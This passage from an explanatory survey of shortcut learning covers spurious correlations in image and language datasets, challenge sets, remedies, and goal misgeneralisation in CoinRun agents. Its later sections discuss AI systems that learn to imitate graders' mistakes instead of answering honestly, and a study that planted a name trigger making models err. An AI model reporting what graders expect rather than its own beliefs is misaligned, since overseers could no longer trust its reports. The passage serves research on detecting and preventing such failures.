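Collecting more of the same data does not reliably help either. Geirhos and colleagues observe that shortcuts rarely disappear when a dataset grows, even by orders of magnitude. Under the description-length argument of Marty and colleagues, a perfect shape rule would be worth learning if describing it took fewer extra bits than listing the photographs that background gets wrong. Listing 50 exceptions among 1,000 photographs takes about 280 bits. With 10,000 photographs in the same mix, the list takes about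 2,860 bits, so the shape rule has a better chance. But suppose the animals are often far away or half hidden, so that shape gives the wrong answer for 10% of photographs and background for only 5%. The shape rule then has twice as many exceptions at every dataset size, and adding similar data never makes its total description the shorter one.

### Why a larger network can do worse

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, used two image datasets to test how a network's size affects its reliance on a shortcut. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task was to recognise blond hair and the misleading cue was gender, because few of the men were blond. Waterbirds contains photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The researchers divided each dataset into four groups, one for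 each combination of label and cue, and recorded the error on the group where the model did worst. During training they gave the rare groups extra weight so that all four counted equally.

On CelebA, the smallest network had a worst-group error of 12.4% in training and 25.6% in testing. The largest networks fitted every training example and had a lower average test error than the smallest, but their worst-group test error was above 60%. On Waterbirds, the lowest worst-group error was 26.6%, from a model too small to fit all the data. Models large enough to fit all the data had worst-group errors of at least 42.4%.

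A small network can't memorise all the exceptions. When the exceptions carry extra weight in training, relying on the background produces a high loss, so the network has to learn a rule that works for every group. A large network can rely on the background and memorise the exceptions, so the extra weight no longer discourages the shortcut.

Sagawa and colleagues proved this for a linear model that has one intended cue, one misleading cue, and many random features it can use to store individual examples. Among the solutions that fit the training data perfectly, training picks the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. Each stored example adds a roughly fixed amount to that sum, because the random features of different examples barely overlap. A model that relies on the misleading cue must store the exceptions to it, while a model that relies on a noisier intended cue must store a fixed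 share of the whole dataset. When exceptions are rare enough, relying on the misleading cue gives the smaller sum. In the theorem, exceptions make up less than one example in 2,000, and the large model then misclassifies at least two-thirds of its worst group.

Model size alone does not cause the problem. In simulations with 3,000 examples, large models did worse than small ones on the rare groups only when those groups were rare enough and the misleading cue was clean enough. When the four groups were equal in size, large models also did best on the group with the lowest accuracy. Without the extra weight on rare groups, small networks did badly on them too.

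### Partial-input baselines

One way to look for a shortcut is to hide the part of the input that the task depends on. If a model still does well, the rest of the input must contain a cue.

In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. The hypothesis alone should not be enough to tell. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses without the premises. It got 67% right on SNLI, a standard dataset, where always giving the most common answer gets 34%. On MultiNLI, a more varied dataset, it got about 53%, against 35% for the same baseline.

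The clues came from the way people had produced the data. Paid online workers saw a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each of the three labels, using quick methods they had developed. To contradict a premise, they added "nobody" or "never", or wrote that someone was sleeping. To write an implied sentence, they replaced "dog" with "animal" or deleted a few words. For the undecided label, they added a detail or a purpose, which made those sentences longer. The instructions may also have contributed, since their example of an implied sentence mentioned animals outdoors, and both words became typical of that label.

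Gururangan and colleagues then split the test questions into an easy part, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and a hard part, which it got wrong. The best of three full models, which read both sentences, scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. Some of the hard questions may be harder for other reasons, but a gap of more than 20 points makes the overall score of 86.5% much less convincing as a measure of reasoning.

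*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers also do well on sentences written by language models instead of crowd workers, so these sentences contain clues too. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences worked better on other models' sentences than on SNLI, which suggests that the clues are similar across language models and differ from those the workers left.

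A partial-input baseline takes little compute, but it shows only that a dataset contains a shortcut, which a particular model may not use. The baseline also misses any cue that depends on both parts of the input, such as the number of words the two sentences share.

### Challenge sets

A challenge set tests a model on cases where a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that language-inference models label a hypothesis as implied whenever all its words appear in the premise. This rule often works, but "the doctor thanked the nurse" does not imply "the nurse thanked the doctor". In MultiNLI's training set of 392,702 examples, they found 2,158 that support the word-overlap rule and only 261 that contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not, so a model could handle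 them with a second shortcut based on negation.

McCoy and colleagues built a challenge set, HANS, of 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. It covers the word-overlap rule and two narrower versions of it, which apply when the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise or a complete phrase or clause within it. Half of the pairs for each rule follow it, and half break it. They tested four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, a leading language model of the time, which scored 84% on the ordinary test. All four were nearly always right on pairs that followed the rules, but their accuracy on pairs that broke them was below 10% in most cases, although guessing would give 50%. BERT got none right when the hypothesis swapped the subject and the object.

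A low score on a challenge set can also mean that the questions are unfair. McCoy and colleagues checked for this by testing people. Three linguists averaged 97% and online workers 76%. The workers did about equally well on both halves of the set, so their mistakes did not come from the word-overlap rule. Other research had shown that BERT could distinguish subjects from objects, which suggests that the failure came more from the training data than from the network's design.

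Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, used the same approach to find a shortcut based on sentence structure in newer language models. They fine-tuned OLMo-2, an open model, on 21,606 examples in which each kind of fact, such as a country or a genre, had its own grammatical pattern. The 13-billion-parameter version got 94% of facts right in their usual pattern but only 40% in a pattern that belonged to another kind of fact. A model that had merely stored which names go together would have done equally well with either pattern. When the researchers kept the usual pattern but replaced key words with their opposites, accuracy was still 93%, even though the questions' meaning had changed. The drop between patterns did not consistently shrink as models got larger. It was 51 points with 1 billion parameters, 41 with 7 billion and 54 with 13 billion.

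Shaib and colleagues also tested models as their developers had released them. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2's score on judging the sentiment of messages fell from 85% to 48% when reworded prompts used an unfamiliar pattern. Llama-4-Maverick, a larger model from Meta, dropped only from 84% to 81% on a language-inference task, so the problem's severity depends on the model and the task.

Challenge sets are limited because someone must first guess the shortcut. Researchers designed the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense, to be free of shortcuts. But Geirhos and colleagues recount that language models began to do suspiciously well on it, and that it contained more shortcuts than its designers had foreseen.

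### Data from a new source

Testing a model on data collected elsewhere can expose a shortcut that nobody has guessed. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) did this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, using 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: Mount Sinai, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network in Indiana. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen one without. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

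A network trained on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH reached an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from the same two places, but 0.815 on the Indiana images. Surprisingly, it did worse on each place's test images alone than on the two sets combined, with an AUC of 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH.

Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH images, so a network could score well by recognising the hospital instead of the disease. About 92% of the pneumonia cases in the pooled data came from Mount Sinai, compared with about 20% of the other images. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, with no other information, gives an AUC of 0.861. When Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital, it was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images. Small metal markers that technicians place beside the patient were a strong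 clue to the hospital, but most regions of an image were enough to identify it on their own.

To confirm that the difference in disease rates was responsible, they built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients per hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. Only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and the NIH | AUC on the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
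|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the hospital became a better clue to pneumonia, scores on familiar hospitals rose and scores in Indiana fell. The Indiana figures are imprecise, because only 39 of its images showed pneumonia, but the pattern is hard to explain in any other way. Pooling data from several hospitals can still help. In the main experiment, the pooled network had a higher AUC in Indiana than networks trained on data from Mount Sinai alone (0.756) or the NIH alone (0.725), although its AUC of 0.931 on familiar hospitals overstated how well it would perform elsewhere.

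Testing a model on data from a new source reveals only the shortcuts that stop working there. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a network could learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung. Such a network might pass a test at any hospital, yet miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis. Shortcuts can also arise within a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell emergency-department images from ward images without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards, so a model could use the department as a cue for pneumonia.

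### Edited counterfactuals

Researchers can check whether a model relies on a suspected cue by changing only that cue and seeing whether the answer changes. In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) ran this test on the language model Llama 3.1 8B, using hospital discharge summaries. They asked about 16 diseases for which gender is not evidence either way, and swapped a single gender word in the input. Depending on the disease, the diagnosis changed in 9.7% to 53.5% of cases. The test doesn't require knowing the right diagnosis, because if the model gives two different answers to the same evidence, at least one must be wrong.

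The method still requires someone to suggest the cue. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automated that step for text. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a small program that returns true or false. Statistical tests select the patterns associated with a particular label, and the tests are repeated on separate data to remove chance associations. A language model then edits each pattern out of real examples while keeping their meaning, and the procedure measures whether the classifier becomes less likely to give the associated label.

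On BERT trained on MultiNLI, 9 of the 10 patterns passed this last check, including known ones such as word overlap and negation. On RoBERTa, a related network trained on the same task, only 6 passed, and patterns associated with contradiction that BERT relied on had no effect. In a sentiment task, the procedure found no pattern that the model relied on. A correlation in the data is a reason to test a model but doesn't prove that the model uses it. The search is limited to patterns that a language model can propose and a short program can detect, so it suits words better than the texture of an X-ray.

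### Confidence as a warning sign

A model that relies on a shortcut usually appears confident. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) generated profiles of 20,000 fictional people and controlled how often a surname determined facts such as birthplace. They trained small language models on some of the profiles, then asked about people who weren't in the training data. When surnames carried no information, several standard methods could detect invented answers from the model's uncertainty or internal state. When surnames determined the facts 90% of the time, most of these methods failed because the model was confident in the answer the surname suggested. Training the models to reply "I don't know" about unfamiliar people also worked less well, and increasing their size from 100 million to 1 billion parameters didn't help.

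Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-5 and several open models. The more often the people and things in a question and its answer appeared together in Wikipedia articles, the more confident and consistent the models were, even when they were wrong. Appearing together is only a rough measure of misleading correlation, since many such pairs are truly related. But the result is a reason not to treat a model's consistency as evidence that it has avoided a shortcut.

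### What the remedies require

Most remedies work only if developers already know something about the shortcut.

| Remedy | What developers must know beforehand |
|---|---|
| Rebalancing the groups | The cue, and its value for each training example |
| Worst-group training | The cue, and its value for each training example |
| Last-layer retraining | Enough to collect a small set in which the cue doesn't predict the label |
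| Down-weighting examples that a partial-input model gets right | Which part of the input contains the cue |
| Counterfactual data, in training or in use | The cue, and how to change it without changing the right answer |
| Automatic discovery followed by retraining | No particular cue, but a program must be able to detect it |
| Correction based on the model's internal layers | Nothing about the cue |

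In the cow and camel example, developers could rebalance the data by keeping the 50 exceptions and only 50 of the other photographs, 25 of each animal. A network that relied on the background would then have to memorise half of the set. Sagawa and colleagues tried this on CelebA, keeping 3.4% of the images. A large network trained on these had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small network trained on all the images with extra weight on the rare groups. Their average errors were about the same, at 11.1% and 11.3%.

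Throwing away 96.6% of the data worked better than reweighting it because a large network can bring its loss on every example close to zero, and multiplying such a small loss by a larger weight changes very little. Discarding common examples removes the ones that the network would have had to memorise if it had relied on the intended cue. It can also leave little data. CelebA still had about 5,500 images, but Waterbirds had only about 220, which was enough because the model started from the features of a network already trained on other photographs.

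Discarding the easy examples can backfire. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if developers remove every contradiction containing the word "no", the word remains mostly in the other two categories and becomes a new shortcut. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) instead keeps such examples but gives them less influence, using a hypothesis-only model to identify them. Turning this mechanism off lowered accuracy on SNLI by only 0.20 points, but a test set with the same clues as the training set is poorly suited to measuring the benefit.

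**Worst-group training.** Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues studied a method that minimises the average loss of whichever group has the highest. Each cell below gives average test accuracy, then accuracy on the worst group.

| Dataset and regularisation | Ordinary training | Worst-group training |
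|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 97.3%, 60.0% | 97.4%, 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, strong weight decay | 95.7%, 21.3% | 96.6%, 84.6% |
| CelebA, standard | 94.8%, 41.1% | 94.7%, 41.1% |
| CelebA, strong weight decay | 95.8%, 37.8% | 93.5%, 86.7% |
| MultiNLI, standard | 82.5%, 65.7% | 82.0%, 66.4% |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 82.8%, 66.0% | 81.4%, 77.7% |

With standard settings, the networks memorised the rare groups, so no group had a high training loss for the method to reduce. Weight decay 1,000 to 10,000 times stronger than usual prevented this on the image datasets. The network then had to lose accuracy on some groups, and the training objective determined which ones. Under ordinary training, it was the rare groups. Strong weight decay by itself therefore stopped the network from memorising the exceptions without making it learn the rule that explains them, and worst-group accuracy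 on Waterbirds fell from 60.0% to 21.3%.

The earlier layers of a network turn an image into a list of features, and the last layer weighs them to choose an answer. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko (2022) argued that ordinarily trained networks often learn the intended features well enough but give the misleading ones too much weight. The paper proposed freezing the earlier layers and retraining the last one on a small dataset where the misleading features don't predict the answer. For large networks trained on ImageNet, this took minutes on a single graphics processor and reduced their reliance on backgrounds and textures.

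Last-layer retraining can't recover a feature that the earlier layers have discarded. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, found that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer, and they improved worst-group accuracy by retraining on features from all the layers. Last-layer retraining also requires a group-balanced dataset, as *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) notes. Ravuru and Srivastava used their automatically discovered patterns to build one without labelling the groups by hand. This raised accuracy on HANS by up to 12.58 points and, on a dataset of online comments, matched the 70.1% worst-group accuracy of last-layer retraining with hand-made labels.

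**Counterfactual data.** Developers can also add examples in which the cue suggests the wrong answer. If they paste each of the 1,000 animals onto the opposite background and add the copies to the training set, the background matches the animal in exactly half of the 2,000 images. McCoy and colleagues enlarged MultiNLI by about 8% by adding 30,000 new sentence pairs built like those in HANS. Most of the retrained models did very well on HANS, and BERT's accuracy on the ordinary test rose from 84.1% to 84.4%.

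To find out whether BERT had learned more than the templates, they left some kinds of sentence out of the added data. BERT handled some of the missing kinds correctly. But when the added data included passive sentences that did not imply the hypothesis and none that did, BERT got every one of the missing kind wrong. It had probably learned a new shortcut, that a passive premise never implies the hypothesis. Added data therefore has to vary the cue and also include different right answers for the same kind of sentence.

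An edit must also remove every trace of the cue. Geirhos and colleagues describe a hiring tool at Amazon that had learned to prefer men. Removing applicants' names didn't help, because the model could infer gender from other details, such as the name of a women's college.

### Removing a shortcut after training

People who use a language model often can't retrain it. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) change the input instead. They make one copy of the input for each possible value of the cue, run the model on every copy, and average the answers.

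Suppose shape and background are independent clues for each kind of animal, and a network combines them correctly for the photographs it was trained on. Grass then multiplies the odds of a cow by 19 (95 divided by 5), and sand divides them by 19. If an animal's shape makes a cow twice as likely as a camel, the network's probability for a cow is 97% on grass and about 10% on sand. The average is 53%, whichever background the original photograph had. This still favours a cow, though it is lower than the 67% that the shape alone would justify. Matton and colleagues prove that averaging with fixed weights always ranks inputs in the same order as the best predictor that ignores the cue, even though the probabilities can be wrong. The method only works if the network has learned something besides the background. Otherwise its probability for a cow would be 95% on grass and 5% on sand for every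 animal, and the average would always be 50%.

In one test, they had language models judge solutions to mathematics problems when the user had added an opinion. They fine-tuned the models on data where the opinion was a strong clue, then reversed the relationship in the test. The AUC was 0.06, far worse than guessing, and averaging over different opinions raised it to 0.73. Models trained on balanced data reached 0.69. In a second set-up, where fine-tuning covered only the answers, averaging reached 0.68 and balanced training 0.79. Models without any fine-tuning also tended to agree with the user, and averaging raised their AUC from 0.11 to 0.61.

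Sakib and colleagues tried to correct answers without knowing the cue. Their method checks which answer a model favours at an early layer and the last one. If the preference grows between them, the method reinforces it. If the model favours "yes" at the early layer and that preference hardly grows, the method pushes against it. If the two layers favour different answers, the method leaves the answer unchanged. On the discharge summaries, this fixed 17.7% of the wrong diagnoses and made 1.3% of the correct ones wrong. Swapping the gender word had changed 53.5% of the diagnoses for hypertension, the disease it affected most, and still changed 38.0% after the correction.

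## 2018 to 2022: game-playing agents that memorise levels or learn the wrong goal

In reinforcement learning, the model is an agent that takes a series of actions, such as moves in a video game, whereas a classifier gives one answer to each input. The designers assign a numerical reward to the outcomes they want, without specifying the right action for each situation, and training makes the actions that lead to more reward more likely. Such agents can also memorise or rely on shortcuts, but until about 2018 the usual benchmarks could not reveal either problem.

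### Scoring agents on their training levels

Researchers typically trained an agent on a game and reported its score on the same game. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues pointed out in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that the most common benchmarks encouraged this. Because the training and test sets were identical, no generalisation gap could appear, and researchers had little reason to use dropout or other regularisers.

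*Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, a 2018 study of several simple games, tested agents on levels they had not trained on. Agents trained on a single level of a Zelda-like game scored close to the maximum on that level, but on new levels they often did worse than an agent choosing its moves at random. Training on four levels instead of one raised scores on new levels only slightly.

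### How many levels close the gap

Cobbe and colleagues built CoinRun, a game in which a program generates as many levels as an experiment needs. The agent starts at the far left of each level and has to get past obstacles and monsters to a coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. They trained agents on between 100 and 16,000 levels, and one agent on an unlimited supply, then tested them all on new levels from the same generator. Every agent had the same total amount of play. The agent with unlimited levels saw about two million, so an agent with 100 must have played each one roughly 20,000 times.

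The table gives the share of levels in which the agent reached the coin, first on its training levels and then on new ones.

| Training levels | Three-layer network | Deeper network |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5%, 66.8% | 99.4%, 66.6% |
| 500 | 97.9%, 70.5% | 99.2%, 80.3% |
| 1,000 | 95.7%, 72.5% | 97.7%, 84.8% |
| 4,000 | 90.2%, 78.4% | 97.7%, 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 89.2%, 87.6% | 98.0%, 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 90.9%, 90.0% | 98.1%, 98.3% |

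When trained on 100 levels, a three-layer network and a deeper one were both nearly perfect on those levels but failed a third of new ones. The deeper network's gap between training and new-level scores was below two points at 4,000 training levels and almost gone at 16,000. The three-layer network needed more levels to reach a similarly small gap, and its training score fell as levels were added, as one would expect if it had been memorising levels and was running out of capacity.

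The number of levels needed depends on the game. In a maze game where the agent sees only the cells around it, an agent trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92% of them and 68% of new ones. An agent trained on 16,000 mazes still solved only 87% of new ones, and the gap between training and new mazes didn't close until there were about 128,000 training mazes. In a harder version of CoinRun, with many coins per level, training on more levels also improved the score on the training levels, from 10.4 points with 1,600 levels to 15.2 with 409,600. An agent that only memorised levels would do worse as the number of levels grew. Cobbe and colleagues think the score improved because a larger set contains more levels of every difficulty, so the agent learns skills on some levels that help it with others.

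They also tried the standard remedies on the deeper network with 500 training levels. Weight decay narrowed the gap more than dropout did. Data augmentation, which covered random rectangles of the screen with random colours, also helped, as did batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network during training. Combining these last two with weight decay was only slightly better than using one of them, perhaps because they all address the same causes of overfitting.

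Adding randomness to the agent's behaviour helped more than any of these. The researchers either replaced some of its moves with random ones or gave it a bonus for keeping its choices varied. One plausible reason is that a memorised sequence of moves stops working once a random move takes the agent off its route. However, Cobbe and colleagues cite earlier maze experiments in which similar measures often failed to prevent memorisation, and they had little success combining randomness with the other remedies.

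The OpenAI team concluded in a post about the study, *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, that its earlier agents had been overfitting. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues then extended the approach to Procgen, a set of 16 games with generated levels, in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*.

### A coin that never moves

Every CoinRun level has its coin at the far right, including the levels held out for testing, so an agent that runs right and dodges obstacles does as well on the held-out test as one that looks for the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), researchers trained agents on 100,000 levels and then moved the coin to random places. That was over six times as many levels as had closed the gap for the deeper network. The agents still avoided monsters and obstacles, but they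 generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it fairly often, so its raw score can mislead. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later replication, the standard agent got the moved coin in 59% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. That small difference could have come from better survival skills. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) checked more directly in *Goal Misgeneralization* and found that the agent earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible.

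When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents became much more likely to go for it, and larger shares helped further. In the experiments of Shah and colleagues, varying the coin's position within the last fifth of each level was enough for agents to find coins elsewhere in the level too. A modest number of cases that separated the two rules was more effective than 100,000 cases without that variation, just as the single extra sum was enough to rule out "add 3".

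Two parts of the agent's network learned different shortcuts from the same training data. The output that chose the moves learned to go right. The critic, a second output that estimated the reward still to come and guided the training of the first, learned to value the wall at the end of a level. Its estimate was high near the wall whether or not a coin was there. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, even though the critic's estimate was highest just in front of it.

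### Competence with the wrong goal

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation as a failure in which a learned program competently pursues an undesired goal that gave good results in training but gives bad results in new situations. It can happen even if the specification, here the reward, was correct. In CoinRun, the agent earned reward only for getting the coin. If the designers had rewarded distance travelled, the same behaviour would have resulted from a faulty reward.

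The definition counts as a goal any task that the program's behaviour in a given setting can be described as performing well, whether or not the program represents that goal internally or wants anything. The program must also be able to perform the intended task in the new setting, which the researchers provisionally take to mean that it would do so after a little further tuning. If it can't, the failure is classed as a lack of ability.

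Memorisation is a failure of ability, because an agent that has stored the moves that solve one maze wanders or gets stuck if it starts from a different square. An agent that has learned to reach the top right corner can get there from any square in any maze, but it goes there even when the cheese is somewhere else. Langosco and colleagues tested whether a calculation could distinguish the two kinds of agent. They generated paths for each on a grid and compared how well each path fitted a goal-seeking agent and a fixed set of reflexes. The calculation gave a probability of over 99.9% that the paths to the wrong place came from a goal-seeking agent, and about 7% for the paths of the agent with a memorised route.

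"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" lists a varied training environment as a condition for goal misgeneralisation, because without it agents tend to memorise sequences of moves. Adding levels can therefore replace memorisation with goal misgeneralisation. An agent trained on 100 levels may die at the first unfamiliar obstacle, while one trained on 100,000 is skilled enough to pursue the wrong goal in new levels.

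An agent that skilfully pursues the wrong goal can do worse than an incompetent one. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know. In training, an expert partner often visited them in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers swapped in a partner that always chose a wrong order, the agent kept following it and collecting penalties, although its inputs included the rewards it was receiving. It scored far below an agent moving at random. When they instead flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map, which hurt its score less.

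The missing variety may be hard to notice. In another of their games, agents earned points for apples, lost points to monsters, and could pick up shields, which destroyed monsters but earned no points. Some agents trained for at least three billion steps, but only on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present. In longer episodes, they kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after most of the monsters were gone. Training on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, fixed the problem.

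A language model showed the same kind of failure after learning from only ten examples. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, sample dialogues in which a computer evaluated expressions such as x + y − 3. Each expression had exactly two unknowns, and the computer asked for both values before answering. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. Every example included a question to the user, so the examples were consistent with both the intended rule of asking only for missing values and a rule of always asking at least one question.

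Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to produce the failure, and they say those examples give little information about how common it is.

### How many exceptions are enough

The 2% figure from CoinRun doesn't hold for other games. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues varied the share of levels where the intended goal and a rival goal required different behaviour. In a maze with cheese usually in the corner, and in a game about collecting keys to open chests, agents given ordinary training learned the wrong goal until such levels made up about 10% of the total. In a third game, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, about 1% was enough to prevent this.

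They also prove that a small share may not be enough. Let α be the share of levels that separate the goals, and let rewards run from 0 to 1. An agent that pursues the rival goal perfectly does as well as possible on all the other levels, so its average reward is at most α below the best achievable. If training stops once the average is within ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, training can end with this agent, though the theorem doesn't show that it will. The standard CoinRun agent in the replication missed about 41% of moved coins, so if 2% of levels had moved coins, its success rate would fall by only about 0.8 percentage points. Yet training with that share was enough to change what the agents learned.

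Because informative levels are rare, Abdel Sadek and colleagues proposed showing the agent more of them, without anyone having to know the rival goal. For each level, a program estimates the regret, which is the best possible agent's reward minus the current agent's, and then trains the agent mainly on levels with high regret. If the agent runs to the corner and ignores the cheese, levels with cheese elsewhere have high regret and appear more often. An agent that comes within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret is provably within ε of the best reward on every mix of levels.

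In the corner maze, every version tested learned the intended goal when only 1% of levels distinguished the two goals. The strongest version, which could edit levels and calculate regret exactly, was robust in all three games at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000. But exact regret is seldom available, and in the keys game, a version that estimated it from the agent's own best past scores did worse than ordinary training. The method also needs a correct reward on the rare levels and a way to generate them, since it can't select a level with a misplaced coin if none can arise.

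Even complete data about the goal may not determine what an agent does in new situations, because earlier training can still affect its behaviour. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, most of them on one target and then on another. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, in combinations absent from training. In about 90% of held-out pairs, a single score per object correctly predicted which of the two an agent would reach more often. Agents were still drawn to features of the first target after training on the second, even if the second target didn't share them.

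Shape usually influenced these agents more than colour. But Langosco and colleagues had found that a maze agent trained to reach a yellow line followed colour instead, choosing a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. A general preference for shape or colour therefore does not reliably predict which cue a particular agent will follow.

More variety can also hinder learning. In *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026), agents trained on more varied tasks lost less performance when the mix of tasks changed. But over a long sequence of changes, a small amount of variety helped agents learn each new mix, while a large amount made it harder.

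### Honest answers and expected answers

Moving the coin could show which of the two rules an agent had learned. The 2021 essay *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes a case in which people may be unable to label the examples that would separate two rules. An AI system learns a task, such as making money, and also learns to answer questions about the world. Its developers train it on questions that people can answer reliably, and hope that it will then also report information that only it has, such as why it predicts that two companies will merge.

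Two policies, or rules for choosing answers, fit this training data. The intended policy is to answer honestly, to the best of the system's knowledge. The instrumental policy is to give whatever answer gets a low loss, for example by predicting what a person would say. They differ on questions that people can't answer, which are missing from the training set because nobody can label them.

Christiano gave two reasons why training might favour the instrumental policy. If people make predictable mistakes in the training answers, a system that predicts those mistakes gets a lower loss than one that answers honestly. And if the system's main task already requires it to predict people, it can reuse that ability, whereas answering honestly may require it to learn a separate way to put its internal information into words.

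The description-length formula of Marty and colleagues shows how the amount of data affects the risk that a model learns to reproduce people's mistakes instead of answering honestly. Suppose the instrumental policy, which reproduces the mistakes, takes 500 more bits to describe than honest answering, but honest answering needs an extra 0.1 bits per example because some labels are wrong. The instrumental policy then has the shorter total description once there are more than 5,000 examples, so collecting more answers from the same people makes the problem worse. If all the labels are correct, adding more favours neither policy, and the outcome depends on which is easier to learn.

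Optimists reply that honesty is the easier policy to learn. Christiano wrote that many of the optimistic machine learning researchers he had talked to expected sufficiently capable models to generalise by reporting their beliefs. They hope that a simple translation exists from a model's picture of the world into language, and that gradient descent will find it. Many alignment researchers doubted the whole project. Christiano shared the worry about the instrumental policy but wanted to find the simplest case in which the approach fails before calling the problem hard. He asked for experiments in a follow-up, *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*.

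Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned the argument into theorems. They call an answer honest if the system considers it the most probable, and a system robustly capable if it earns the highest possible training reward under every change in its environment. If the grader makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable system imitates the grader. If the grader makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an imitator. For example, an engineer might label simple programs correctly but miss subtle bugs in harder ones. A system trained on the simple programs could learn either to find bugs or to predict the engineer's verdict.

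The second theorem assumes a training method that doesn't favour any system over others that do equally well in training. This is close to the assumption behind the No Free Lunch theorems. The optimists reject this assumption because their case depends on training favouring honest answers, so the theorem doesn't refute them. But it does mean that correct feedback can't guarantee honesty without a suitable inductive bias or some information about the system beyond its behaviour.

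Some researchers have looked for that information inside the model. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal values, to tell right answers from wrong ones. The best method recovered 89% of the difference in AUC between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train the probe. This supports the optimists' premise that a simple translation can exist. However, the researchers planted the errors themselves, and a model that learned to predict people in ordinary training might store the right answers differently.

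*Spilling the Beans* (2025) tests more directly what feedback teaches. Researchers fine-tuned a model to say whether its previous answer had been correct, which made it more honest in other situations too. They then repeated the training with only hard questions on which the model consistently gave a wrong answer, usually the same one. Most of the wider gain in honesty disappeared when the statements it was trained to make were true but contradicted what it appeared to believe, and much of the gain returned when they were false but matched its apparent belief. On questions where a model knows more than its graders, or is confidently wrong, rewarding the answers that graders think are true may therefore fail to teach it to report its beliefs.

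## 2022 onwards: the dataset size at which a general rule replaces memorisation

The CoinRun experiments showed roughly how many training levels an agent needed to generalise, but not why it needed that many. Since 2022, researchers have studied that question on much smaller tasks, where they can list every possible input and sometimes work out exactly what a trained network computes.

### Grokking

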